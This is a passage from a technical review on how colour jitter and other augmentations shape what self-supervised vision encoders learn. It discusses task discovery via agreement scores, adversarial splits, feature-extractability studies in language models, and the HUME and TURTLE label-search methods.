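An encoder is equivariant to a change if its output alters in a predictable way whenever the input changes:

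$$f(t(x)) = M_t\, f(x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a transformation that depends only on the change *t*, not on the image. Invariance is the special case in which $M_t$ leaves the output unchanged. An equivariant encoder might represent hue as an angle, so that shifting every hue in the picture by 30° rotates that part of the output by 30°. AugSelf infers the change from two representations, while an equivariant objective predicts the second representation from the first and the known change. Both fail if the encoder discards colour, but only the equivariant objective requires the output to change in the same way for every image.

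A related approach gives the projection head the augmentation applied to each view as an extra input. The head can then cancel the change, so the encoder does not have to become invariant. In the two-bit example, *m* is −1 if jitter flipped a view's colour and 1 if it did not. The encoder receives the colour *cm*. A head that also receives *m* can multiply *cm* by *m* to recover the original colour, *c*, in both views.

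Colour recovered this way is the same in both views, so its correlation is 1 whatever the flip probability *p*. With *q* = 0.1 for shape, a minimum-norm classifier then outputs −0.22 for a blue fire engine, the same as without jitter, and so follows colour. A head that can undo the jitter can also use colour to match the views, so jitter no longer blocks that shortcut. Real jitter is harder to reverse because greyscale conversion destroys the hue and extreme brightness turns different colours into the same white, so some pressure to learn other cues would remain. AugSelf avoids the problem because its matching loss does not use the settings.

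Two 2026 methods described in the theory section, one by Smith and one by Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, could also keep colour in the representation. The second works without the augmentation settings, so it also applies to video.

### Augmentations, losses and tasks

The table below combines these results with those of the SimCLR ablations. "Probably" marks effects that follow from how the augmentation works but that the experiments above did not isolate. For texture replacement and rotation, the table lists the effects that Xiao and colleagues measured with LooC on damaged photographs and on objects seen from unusual angles.

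| Augmentation | What it makes the network ignore | Tasks helped | Tasks harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Position, size and missing parts | Recognising single objects, including partly hidden ones | Locating points on a face; telling apart objects that share a scene |
| Horizontal flipping | Left and right | Probably object recognition | Probably reading text, or telling a left hand from a right |
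| Colour jitter with greyscale | Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast | Recognising everyday objects; flowers in sharp photographs | Coloured textures; flowers and food in small images |
| Planckian jitter | Colour of the light, with less loss of surface colour | Birds and coloured textures, compared with ordinary jitter | Everyday objects in small images, compared with ordinary jitter |
| Blur | Fine detail | ImageNet classification, slightly | Probably telling apart fine surface patterns |
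| Rotation | Which way up the image is | Objects at unusual angles (29.2 to 34.2 per cent) | Detecting orientation; damaged photographs (48.2 to 42.7 per cent) |
| Texture replacement | Surface patterns | Damaged photographs (48.2 to 51.3 per cent) | Probably identifying materials |

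## Task discovery: searching for labellings that networks learn consistently

Most of the tests described so far begin with a cue that a researcher already suspects, such as colour or shape, and measure how a network handles it. These tests can miss a cue that nobody thought of. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the network and the images fixed and searches for labellings that the network would learn well. If many of these labellings sort the images by colour, colour is probably among the cues that the network learns easily.

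A task here is any division of a set of images into two classes. "Fire engine or car", "red or blue", and labels chosen by tossing a coin for each image are all tasks. A large network can memorise the training labels in all three cases, so training accuracy does not distinguish them. Accuracy on new images would distinguish them, but measuring it requires correct labels for those images, which a labelling of the training images does not supply.

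### The agreement score

Atanov and colleagues instead train two networks on the same labelled images and check whether they give the same answers on new ones. The agreement score of a task τ is

$$\mathrm{AS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{w_1, w_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big[f(x; w_1) = f(x; w_2)\big]$$

where *f*(*x*; *w*) is the class that a network with weights *w* gives to a new image *x*, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights after two training runs. The runs differ only in their randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. If two networks trained on vehicles give the same answer for nine out of ten new photographs, the estimated score is 0.9.

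To see what range the score can take, imagine training many networks on the same labels. If a share *p* of them calls a certain photograph a fire engine, two networks picked at random agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²:

| Networks answering "fire engine" | Probability that two agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The agreement score is the average of this probability over all new photographs, so with two classes it lies between 0.5 and 1. A score of 0.85 could mean that about 92 per cent of networks give the same answer for each photograph, or that all networks agree on 70 per cent of the photographs and split evenly on the rest.

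Networks cannot generalise well on a task with a low score. If they split evenly on a photograph, half of them are wrong whatever its correct label is. Atanov and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{ACC}(\hat\tau) \;\geq\; \mathrm{AS}(\tau) \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{ACC}(\tilde\tau) - 1$$

where ACC is the average accuracy of the networks on the new images. The labelling $\tilde\tau$ may give the new images any labels at all. By the right-hand inequality, networks that are 95 per cent accurate must agree at least 90 per cent of the time, and a task with a score of 0.7 cannot yield more than 85 per cent accuracy. The labelling $\hat\tau$ gives each new image the answer that most of the networks give. Measured against those labels, average accuracy is at least as high as the agreement score.

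A high agreement score does not guarantee generalisation, because most networks may give the same wrong answer. Suppose the training images are red fire engines and blue cars, and the new images are blue fire engines and red cars. If every network classifies by colour, the agreement score is 1 and the accuracy is 0. The score measures how much the networks' answers vary between training runs (variance), but not how far the typical answer is from the correct one (bias). Atanov and colleagues also use this gap between agreement and accuracy in their adversarial splits, which give two tasks the same labels in training and opposite labels in testing.

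### Human and random labellings of CIFAR-10

Atanov and colleagues first checked that the score separates sensible labels from arbitrary ones. They used CIFAR-10, with 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for comparing the networks' predictions. They made 20 human-labelled tasks by randomly splitting the ten object classes into two groups of five, and another 20 tasks by giving each image a random label. They then trained two ResNet-18s on each task for 100 epochs, long enough to fit all the training labels.

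The random labellings scored close to 0.5, the lowest possible value, and the human ones scored around 0.85. Vision transformers and plain fully connected networks also separated the two groups, though both scored lower than ResNet-18.

The source of the randomness made little difference. When the initial weights, the image order and the small variations in graphics-card arithmetic are all fixed, two runs are identical, so every task scores 1. Varying any one of the three produced the gap between human and random labels.

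The size of the training set matters more. With fewer training images, the score fell for human labellings but rose for random ones. Atanov and colleagues suggest that networks trained on very few images barely change from their initial state, in which their predictions are already similar. A high score is therefore informative only if the training set is large enough to change the networks' predictions.

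*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later used the agreement score to measure how well a labelling matches a network's inductive biases, the tendencies, such as feature preference, that lead training to one solution when several fit the data equally well. However, the score evaluates one labelling at a time, so a high score for "red or blue" does not by itself show that a network would use colour rather than shape.

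### How the search works

There are 2 to the power of 45,000 ways to label the training images, and all 20 random labellings scored close to 0.5, so high scores must be rare. Atanov and colleagues therefore search by gradient descent, which requires labels that can change gradually. A third network, the task network, takes an image and outputs the probability that its label is 1. Changing the task network's weights changes the labelling.

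Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program creates two networks with new random weights.
2. It trains both for up to 50 steps to predict the task network's probabilities, using 512 new images at each step.
3. Before each update, it measures how closely the two networks agree on the images they are about to learn from.
4. It calculates how a small change to the task network would have altered this agreement, and changes the task network to increase it.

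The last step uses the most computing resources. Changing the label of one photograph would change the next update of both networks, and therefore every later update. The program treats all the updates as one long calculation and differentiates through it, which is called unrolling. This takes so much memory that Atanov and colleagues recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, and even then the search needs a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. A full search took about 24 hours.

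Fifty steps use 25,600 images, fewer than the training set contains. Each batch is therefore new to both networks when the program measures their agreement, so it needs no separate test set. The search measure also differs from the agreement score by accounting for the networks' confidence. Its rank correlation with the full score was 0.92, and the researchers recalculated the full score for the tasks they found.

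Such short training may still favour labellings based on cues that networks learn quickly. The program also ends a round early once agreement has stayed above 0.6 for more than three steps. In the two-bit example, the network learned the stronger colour cue before shape, so a search based on early training could find more colour tasks than one that trains for longer. The correlation of 0.92 is evidence against a large effect, but much of that correlation could come from the wide gap between random labels and all the others.

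### Keeping the tasks different

The search as described finds only one task. Running it again from different starting points produced much the same task each time, so Atanov and colleagues added a penalty for similarity. They define the similarity of two tasks as

$$\mathrm{sim}(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \max\big\{\,P[\tau_1(x)=\tau_2(x)],\; P[\tau_1(x)\neq\tau_2(x)]\,\big\}$$

where *P* is the share of images for which the statement holds. The maximum is there because swapping the names of the two classes does not produce a new task. "Red is 1, blue is 0" and "red is 0, blue is 1" have a similarity of 1. The lowest possible value is 0.5, when knowing an image's label in one task does not help to guess its label in the other.

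All the tasks share an encoder *e*, because training a separate task network for each one would be slow. The encoder turns each image into *d* numbers, which give its position in a *d*-dimensional space. Each task is a flat cut through the centre of that space, with images on one side labelled 1 and those on the other labelled 0. The search adjusts the encoder so that every cut gives a labelling with a high agreement score.

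To stop the cuts from producing similar labellings, the search also minimises a uniformity loss:

$$L_{\text{unif}} = \log\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\exp\big\{\alpha\cos\big(e(x_1),e(x_2)\big)\big\}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two randomly chosen images and α is a positive constant. The loss is Wang and Isola's uniformity term, which spreads the outputs out. It works against the agreement of two trained networks, just as it works against the alignment of two views in SimCLR.

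If the points are spread evenly, two cuts at right angles divide the images into four equal groups, and their labels match on half of the images. The uniformity loss also rules out the trivial solution of giving every image the same label, which any two networks would learn to agree on. In the main experiment, the encoder had 32 outputs, and Atanov and colleagues made 32 cuts at right angles. The average similarity between the resulting tasks was 0.51, and their agreement scores were about as high as those of the human labellings. When they gave the uniformity loss more weight, the scores mostly stayed high, even with the similarity close to its minimum.

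The same photographs can have many unrelated labellings that networks learn consistently. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, all the discovered tasks scored above 0.8, while divisions of the original classes scored below 0.65. Atanov and colleagues think the divisions scored lower because Tiny ImageNet contains closely related classes, and a random division often separates two of them.

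### Tasks that mean nothing to people

A labelling can have high agreement without corresponding to an object or even a visible pattern. Atanov and colleagues labelled each image by whether the green value of one fixed pixel was above a threshold, chosen to divide the images evenly. This "green pixel" task has an agreement score of about 0.98, and a network trained on it reached 96 per cent accuracy on new images.

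The network did use that one pixel. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the other pixels with random noise, but fell to 50 per cent when they randomised only the chosen pixel. A person would probably see no difference between examples from the two classes.

SimCLR's augmentations would make this cue almost useless for matching views. A random crop moves a different part of the photograph into the chosen position, and colour jitter changes the green value. An encoder trained with these augmentations should therefore lose most of the information needed for the green pixel task. Cropping alone might cause this loss, so when an encoder loses a cue that involves colour, colour jitter is not necessarily the reason.

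Labels generated by untrained networks also score highly. Atanov and colleagues sorted all the images by the output of a ResNet-18 with random weights and split them in half. Networks trained on the resulting labels agreed about 85 per cent of the time, as often as on human labellings. This result is for PyTorch's default initialisation, and others might give different results. Hermann and Lampinen had found that colour is easy to decode from untrained networks, so some of these labellings may largely follow colour, though Atanov and colleagues did not test this.

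Drawing random networks is a much simpler way to find tasks than gradient descent through 50 updates, but it produces tasks that are too alike. The average similarity among 32 of them was 0.68. Atanov and colleagues tried keeping only tasks with a similarity of at most 0.55 to those already collected, but this required drawing far too many networks to be practical, and the agreement scores fell slightly.

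Which tasks score highly also depends on the architecture. The scores of ResNet-18 and a fully connected network had a correlation of 0.8 on human labellings, but only 0.17 on the tasks found with ResNet-18. So if a search with one architecture finds many colour tasks, another architecture may learn them less consistently.

### From colours to objects

When Atanov and colleagues looked at photographs from the tasks they found, some of the tasks seemed to follow colour. One task put images with a lot of blue, such as sky or water, in one class and orange images in the other. These examples came from a search with eight outputs, and the tasks became harder to interpret with 32 or 128.

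They also looked for the smallest set of pixels the task network needed to reach its decision. These pixels were more concentrated with eight outputs and scattered across the image with 32. The researchers point out that this shows only where the task network gets its information, and that the same pixels could supply either colour or shape.

Atanov and colleagues then restricted the search to see whether it would find different tasks. They passed each image through a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR and gave the task network the resulting embedding, the list of numbers that the ResNet-50 outputs, instead of the pixels. Three parts of the two searches matter for comparing them:

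| | Search from pixels | Search from SimCLR embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the task network | the image | output of the pretrained ResNet-50 |
| Encoder in the task network | ResNet-18 | two-layer network |
| Input to the two networks that must agree | the image | the image |

The tasks found with SimCLR embeddings looked more like CIFAR-10's object classes. In one of them, the images labelled 1 showed vehicles against various backgrounds. Atanov and colleagues attribute the change to SimCLR's colour jitter, which makes the embeddings less sensitive to colour. Their project page, *Task Discovery* (EPFL, 2022), describes the new tasks as "less colour-based and more semantic-based".

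Besides looking at examples, Atanov and colleagues measured how closely each search could reproduce human labellings. An encoder allows too many labellings to list, so for each human-labelled task they fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's outputs and treated the resulting labelling as the closest one available. They then calculated its similarity to the human labelling.

When the search started from pixels, similarity increased with the number of outputs but stayed fairly low for most human labellings, even with 128 outputs. Similarity was noticeably higher with SimCLR embeddings and the same number of outputs. Atanov and colleagues show the results as curves without giving averages. In the plots published by EPFL, the scale runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for the searches from pixels and from 0.55 to 0.85 for the comparison with SimCLR. If the scales fit the data closely, the best matches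 improved from about 0.75 to about 0.85.

A similarity of 0.85 requires a good deal of information about individual classes. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, and the human-labelled tasks split the ten classes into two groups of five regardless of type. A labelling that perfectly separated vehicles from animals would have an average similarity of only 0.61 to all such splits.

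This measurement is close to an ordinary linear probe, however, because it tests how well a linear classifier can predict object classes from an encoder's outputs. SimCLR encoders were already known to do well on such probes, so the result confirms that their embeddings contain object information that the search can use. It provides little evidence about colour. It also comes from searches with 128 outputs, whereas the colour examples came from a search with eight outputs.

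### What the example photographs can show

For each task, Atanov and colleagues displayed the photographs for which the task network was most confident. These make a pattern easy to see, but they can hide which cue is responsible for it. Take a task based on both cues of the two-bit example, with a score of 0.8 times the shape bit plus 0.5 times the colour bit:

| Image | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
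| Red fire engine | +1.3 | 1 |
| Blue fire engine | +0.3 | 1 |
| Red car | −0.3 | 0 |
| Blue car | −1.3 | 0 |

This task follows shape, because both fire engines get label 1 and both cars get label 0. But the most confident examples would all be red fire engines and blue cars, so a viewer could easily conclude that the task follows colour. If the two weights were swapped, the task would follow colour, but the most confident examples would be the same.

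The vehicle class is more convincing, because its examples have backgrounds of different colours. The blue and orange classes are harder to judge. Many aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 appear against the sky and many ships on water, so a task based on these objects could also produce a row of blue pictures.

Atanov and colleagues also provide unlabelled photographs for readers to sort, but they report no results from people who tried. Good results would show only that people can learn the division, possibly from a different cue than the network uses.

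A direct test would be to convert all the images to greyscale, or shift their hues, then apply the task network again and count how many labels change. Many should change if the task follows hue, and few if it follows outlines. This test would cover every image and would not depend on anyone's impression of selected examples.

Agreement on unfamiliar images provides some indirect evidence that the tasks found from pixels rely on simple cues such as colour. Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their agreement on other datasets, including satellite images, house numbers and pure noise. For ResNet-18, agreement on the tasks found from pixels stayed almost the same across these datasets, while agreement on human labellings varied more. Simple cues are present in almost any image, whereas vehicles and animals are not, which could explain the difference. If the tasks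 found with SimCLR embeddings are based on objects, their scores should also vary more, but Atanov and colleagues do not report them.

### Which network the result describes

The two networks whose agreement guides the search learn from raw pixels in both versions, so SimCLR's colour jitter cannot have changed what they learn easily. Only the task network receives SimCLR's embeddings. Replacing pixels with embeddings therefore changes which labellings the search can propose, but not the networks that evaluate them.

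In the two-bit example, jitter can make colour tasks rarer among the proposed tasks without changing how well networks learn them. If all four combinations of shape and colour appear in training, networks that learn from pixels can learn either "red or blue" or "fire engine or car" consistently, so both tasks get high scores. Tasks can be proposed by drawing random cuts through the shape and colour features of the spectral account. Without jitter, the shape feature has size 0.8 and the colour feature has size 1, and 43 per cent of the cuts follow shape. Flipping the colour bit a quarter of the time shrinks the colour feature to 0.5, and 64 per cent of the cuts then follow shape.

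Real searches are more complicated, because the task network has two trainable layers between the embedding and the cut. These layers could amplify a weak colour feature again, and the uniformity loss would reward this if it helped spread the images out. The agreement score would not prevent it, since networks trained on the pixels learn colour easily. If colour tasks did become rarer, it was probably because a small network had difficulty extracting colour from the embedding. Lee and colleagues' test with rearranged colour channels suggests the same difficulty for another encoder trained with colour jitter.

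The comparison is therefore evidence about which cues are easy to read from a SimCLR encoder, but it does not measure which features a classifier built on that encoder relies on most. Such a classifier might still label a blue fire engine by its colour, even if few of the labellings the search produced were based on colour.

To study the classifier, one would also have to train the two networks on the embeddings. Linear probes would be a poor choice because an ordinary linear classifier with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Two fully trained probes would therefore give the same answers whatever the labels are, and even a random labelling would have an agreement score of 1. Fine-tuning two copies of the encoder would avoid this, because training on the images in different orders can lead them to different solutions. Atanov and colleagues found that a change of order was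 enough to separate human from random labels, though only for networks trained from scratch. Two copies that start from the same pretrained weights may agree more often on any task.

In *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, Gadetsky and Brbić (2023) search for labellings using linear classifiers on pretrained representations. Their method, HUME, relies on the observation that a linear classifier can separate many human labellings whichever representation it uses, rather than on disagreement between training runs. A linear classifier might be able to separate objects by paint colour with an encoder pretrained without colour jitter, but not with one pretrained with strong jitter. Comparing the labellings found with two such encoders would more directly address what a linear probe can learn from each. However, HUME is designed to recover human categories without labels, so it would tend to miss other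 cues that a classifier might use.

### The missing encoder without jitter

Atanov and colleagues include no SimCLR encoder trained without colour jitter in their main experiments or appendices. Their second search replaced pixels with SimCLR embeddings, which introduced a pretrained ResNet-50, a smaller trainable network and the effects of all of SimCLR's augmentations, including cropping and blurring. Any of these changes could have made the tasks more like object classes.

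The SimCLR ablations suggest that jitter accounts for part of the change. In the runs by Grill and colleagues, SimCLR lost 22 points of accuracy without colour distortion, so an encoder pretrained that way should give the search less information about objects, and training it to match crops would favour keeping colour. But its accuracy was still far better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so even this encoder might lead to more object-like tasks than raw pixels do.

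Repeating the search with different encoders could separate these effects. An untrained ResNet-50 would show the effect of changing the architecture, and a SimCLR encoder trained with crops alone would show what pretraining adds without colour jitter. If jitter is responsible, shifting the images' hues should often change the labels in tasks found with the crop-only encoder, and much less often in tasks found with the full SimCLR encoder. If labels changed equally rarely in both sets of tasks, pretraining or cropping would be the better explanation. Both SimCLR encoders would need the same pretraining images, and each search would need several repeats, since one set of eight tasks could contain more colour tasks than another by chance.

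Even with these controls, restricting the search to SimCLR embeddings would bias which learnable tasks it finds. Atanov and colleagues note that such a search finds tasks that are invariant to the chosen augmentations, and they advise against using rotation, for example, when looking for tasks that depend on viewpoint. Colour jitter would be just as unsuitable for finding tasks that depend on colour.

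## Train-test splits that show which of two tasks a network learned

A high agreement score does not show which of two labellings a network would choose when both fit the training images. To find out, Atanov and colleagues use adversarial splits, in which the two tasks have the same labels in training and opposite labels in testing. For tasks τ₁ and τ₂ on a set of images *X*, the two halves are

$$X_{\text{train}} = \{x \in X : \tau_1(x) = \tau_2(x)\}, \qquad X_{\text{test}} = \{x \in X : \tau_1(x) \neq \tau_2(x)\}$$

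Take eight photographs of vehicles, two of each combination of category and paint:

| Photographs | Category, τ₁ (fire engine = 1) | Colour, τ₂ (red = 1) | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: red fire engines | 1 | 1 | training |
| 3 and 4: blue fire engines | 1 | 0 | testing |
| 5 and 6: red cars | 0 | 1 | testing |
| 7 and 8: blue cars | 0 | 0 | training |

A network trained on photographs 1, 2, 7 and 8 gets the category of all four test photographs right if it classifies by category, and none if it classifies by colour. If it answers "fire engine" every time, it gets two right. Each test answer is correct by either category or colour, but never both, so the two accuracies add up to 1. A random split rarely separates the two tasks this way. Of the 70 ways to pick four training photographs from the eight, 69 include at least one blue fire engine or red car, which is evidence during training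 that colour does not determine the label.

Unlike style transfer, this method leaves the pixels and labels unchanged. It needs two tasks that disagree on about half of the images; otherwise, either the set where they agree or the set where they disagree will be small. Task discovery penalises similarity between tasks, which helps to supply such pairs.

### Accuracy on random and adversarial splits

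When Atanov and colleagues paired human labellings of CIFAR-10 with discovered ones, test accuracy on the human labels fell sharply. They then extended the method to tasks with more than two classes by dividing the classes into two groups. In training, every image from the first group has label 1 on the second task, and every image from the second group has label 0. In testing, these labels are swapped. If the second task were to classify colour, all the fire engines and every other class in their group might be red in training and blue in testing.

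| Dataset and task | Source of the second task | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | task discovery | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | untrained ResNet-18 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | untrained ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Accuracy on the random splits is lower than usual partly because the networks trained on only half of the images. Training on all of CIFAR-10 would give an accuracy of about 0.9.

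Only the CIFAR-10 result tests a task that the search discovered. For the other two datasets, Atanov and colleagues used labels from an untrained network, which may partly depend on colour. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the human label is also about colour, so a drop there does not simply mean that the network used colour instead of content.

CelebA has only two answers, so an accuracy of 0.42 means that 58 per cent of the answers matched the untrained network's labels, and the networks were far from following that task alone. The other two results are harder to interpret. A network that chose between the groups of classes entirely by the second task would score 0, so at least 41 per cent of the CIFAR-10 answers were in the correct group. The errors could be confusions between the groups, as the explanation requires, or confusions between classes within a group, which could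 arise because the test images of each class look unlike its training images. Counting the two kinds of error separately would show how common each is.

### Predicting the choice from agreement scores

To see what determines which task a network learns, Atanov and colleagues took ten discovered tasks and four human-labelled ones, made an adversarial split for every pair, and trained a network on each split. They plotted each network's test accuracy on one task against the difference between the two tasks' agreement scores. The networks tended to follow the task with the higher score, and more completely when the difference was large.

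When the scores were close, accuracy was about 0.5 on both tasks. Two networks trained on the same split still agreed on most test images, so their outputs were not random. They had learned a third labelling that matched each of the original tasks about half of the time. On vehicles, for example, a network could classify by colour when the paint is bright and by shape when it is dull.

This is a correlation, and Atanov and colleagues acknowledge that explaining it needs theoretical analysis. The 14 tasks form 91 pairs, but each task appears in 13 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. High agreement and a strong preference could also plausibly have a common cause, since a cue that any network picks up early in training would probably produce both, even if agreement had no effect on preference.

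The two-bit example shows that the rule cannot hold for every kind of classifier. Fully trained linear probes have an agreement score of 1 on every task, but in this example they prefer colour without jitter and shape with enough jitter. A useful predictor for probes would have to measure how easily they can extract each cue from the representation. Language-model researchers have tested such a measure.

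### Ambiguous labels for language models

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used the same kind of split on sentences. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences with label 0 have neither. A model can fit these labels by learning either the rule about grammar or the rule about the word "the". The test sentences have only one of the two properties, so the model's predictions show which rule it learned.

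They paired four linguistic features with five surface features, such as sentence length and capital letters, to make 20 ambiguous tasks. They then fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Twelve had been pretrained on between one million and one billion words, and the public version on about 30 billion. They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it follows neither.

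Before comparing two features, Warstadt and colleagues checked that each model could learn either one alone from unambiguous labels. Most models passed nearly all of these control tasks, even after little pretraining. But on the ambiguous tasks, every model except the public one showed a clear overall bias toward the surface rule, and the public one still followed it much of the time. The models could therefore represent the linguistic features long before they tended to use them over surface features.

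Two models that both follow the surface rule may differ in how much contrary evidence it takes to change that. To measure this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule at between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and those pretrained on one million never switched completely. The results also depended on the surface feature. Even with no sentences replaced, most models ignored sentence length, but they had a strong bias towards capitalisation.

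### Predicting the choice from extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict the choice in advance. They call the feature that always determines the label the target, *t*, and a feature that merely tends to accompany it spurious, *s*. Their measure of how easily a model can extract a feature is minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov (2020) proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs and trains a classifier on the labels received so far. A feature that the classifier learns accurately from few examples needs few bits. Relative extractability is then

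$$R = \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

so a value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. In the easiest version, the target was the presence of the number 1, and *R* was about 1.3. The network learned the correct rule when just 0.1 per cent of the training sequences contained a 2 without the target. In the hardest version, the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, and *R* was about 0.001. The network then kept making errors even when a large share of the sequences contained a 2 without the target.

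For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features from English grammar and fine-tuned several pretrained models on each pair. They recorded the smallest share of counterexamples with which a model reached nearly perfect test performance. This share tended to fall as *R* rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, comparing the extractability of the two features predicted the share better than the extractability of either one alone.

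*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency for a different fine-tuning method. But a model doesn't always use a feature more when it is easier to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) finds that training a model to rely less on a biased feature can make that feature easier to extract from its representations.

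Lovering and colleagues did not establish that extractability causes the preference. They suggest changing extractability through additional training before fine-tuning, and colour jitter already does this for images. If category is the target and paint colour is the spurious feature, stronger jitter should increase the MDL of colour and so raise *R*. A classifier should then need fewer blue fire engines to learn the correct rule. Jitter may also change how easily a network extracts shape, so an experiment would have to measure the MDL of both colour and shape.

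The control tasks and the practice of adding a small share of counterexamples to the training data can be used directly with images. The numerical results don't carry over, because the comparisons were between language models that differed in design or in the amount of text they were trained on, and none varied an augmentation. Lovering and colleagues also updated all the weights when measuring MDL, so a study of linear probes would need to measure it with the encoder frozen.

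They also argue that fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that is not extractable enough after pretraining, but this may not hold for colour. On Birdsnap, fine-tuning closed a 16-point gap between a SimCLR encoder and a supervised one, although nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from relearning colour.

### Labellings that are easy for a linear classifier

Measuring extractability requires choosing a feature first. HUME, a method by Gadetsky and Brbić, works without one and searches for labellings that are easy for linear classifiers to learn. It uses two frozen representations of the same images. A linear layer on the first representation assigns each image a label. HUME then trains a linear classifier on the second representation, using those labels for some of the images, and measures its error on others. It adjusts the labels to lower that error. A separate term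 rewards classes of similar size, since otherwise the search could give every image the same label.

In the main experiments, the first representation came from MoCo-v2 pretrained on the dataset in question, and the second came from a large public model such as DINOv2. Gadetsky and Brbić ran the search 100 times and gave each image its most frequent label. The next table gives the percentage of images whose label agreed with the human label, using the best match between the classes found and the human classes. The last column is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups.

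| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering on both representations | 77.1 | 81.4 | 51.3 |
| HUME with DINOv2 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 55.5 |
| Linear probe on MoCo-v2, trained with labels | 88.9 | 89.5 | 72.5 |

HUME used no labels but did better than the probe on STL-10 and nearly as well on CIFAR-10. It had one advantage over the probe, which was access to DINOv2. On ImageNet, HUME reached 51.1 per cent, ten points more than the best of three other unsupervised methods. It requires the number of classes as an input.

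Among the labellings that HUME produced on CIFAR-10, those with lower error also tended to be closer to the human labels, with a correlation of 0.93 between error and distance. Task discovery from pixels, by contrast, found many labellings that had little to do with the human classes. HUME therefore seems to find human categories largely because it uses two pretrained representations and requires one labelling to suit both.

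A successor called TURTLE, described by Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, no longer needs an encoder pretrained on the dataset in question. It is based on an analysis of what HUME's objective rewards. For two classes and under simplifying assumptions, they show that the loss of a labelling is at least

$$g\,\lVert w_{\text{SVM}} \rVert^2$$

where *g* is a positive factor and $w_{\text{SVM}}$ holds the smallest weights that put every image on the correct side of the boundary with an output of at least 1 in size. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest image, is 1 divided by the length of $w_{\text{SVM}}$. A low loss therefore requires a wide margin, and TURTLE searches for the labelling with the widest margins in one or more representations.

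In the two-bit example, colour jitter would change which task such a search returns. With the features of the spectral account, the margin for "fire engine or car" is $\sqrt{L_s}$, which is 0.8. The margin for "red or blue" is $\sqrt{L_c}$, which is 1 without jitter and 0.5 with jitter at *p* = 0.25. The search would therefore return the colour task without jitter and the category task with it.

On 26 datasets, TURTLE matched CLIP's average accuracy when both used the same CLIP representation, even though CLIP was given the class names and TURTLE was given only the number of classes. The best TURTLE model that used the same representation as CLIP beat it on 13 of the datasets. On five datasets, TURTLE came close to a linear probe trained with labels. Human categories therefore often have wide margins in current representations, but labels still improve accuracy on most of the datasets.

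These results do not show that colour jitter is the reason, because neither study compared encoders trained with and without it. MoCo-v2 and DINOv2 both use jitter in pretraining, which should put colour labellings at a disadvantage. But HUME also reached 85.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 when its second representation came from BiT, a network pretrained with labels. The benchmarks also consist mostly of photographs chosen to show one category each, which may make categories easier to find than in an arbitrary collection.

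### A direct test of the effect of jitter

An experiment could combine these methods to test whether colour jitter makes a classifier follow category instead of colour. Researchers would pretrain SimCLR encoders that differ only in jitter strength, say 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, with several runs at each strength. They would have to control greyscale conversion separately, for example by leaving it out of one series and keeping it at its usual probability in another.

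Rendered vehicles would make the best test images, because the paint can change while everything else stays the same. The training half would contain red fire engines and blue cars, and the test half would contain blue fire engines and red cars. The researchers would train a linear probe on each encoder and, separately, fine-tune a copy of the whole network without colour augmentation. They could also use the score of Warstadt and colleagues here, with 1 for a classifier that always follows category and −1 for one that always follows colour.

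The researchers would first run control tasks, using all four combinations of category and paint to check that a probe can learn each cue alone. If a probe cannot learn colour from the strongly jittered encoder, jitter has removed the cue, and a high score on the split shows only that. If it can, the score measures a preference between two available cues. The researchers should also repeat the probes with standardised features, to remove any preference that comes only from the relative size of the features.

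A second set of encoders, trained with labels and the same augmentations, would show whether the contrastive objective matters. Their pretraining labels should not include vehicles, or the encoders will already have learned to separate fire engines from cars. The main hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Jitter changes the preference mainly through the contrastive objective | Probe scores rise with jitter strength, and rise more for contrastive encoders than for supervised ones |
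| Jitter changes the preference under either objective | Probe scores rise by similar amounts for both kinds of encoder |
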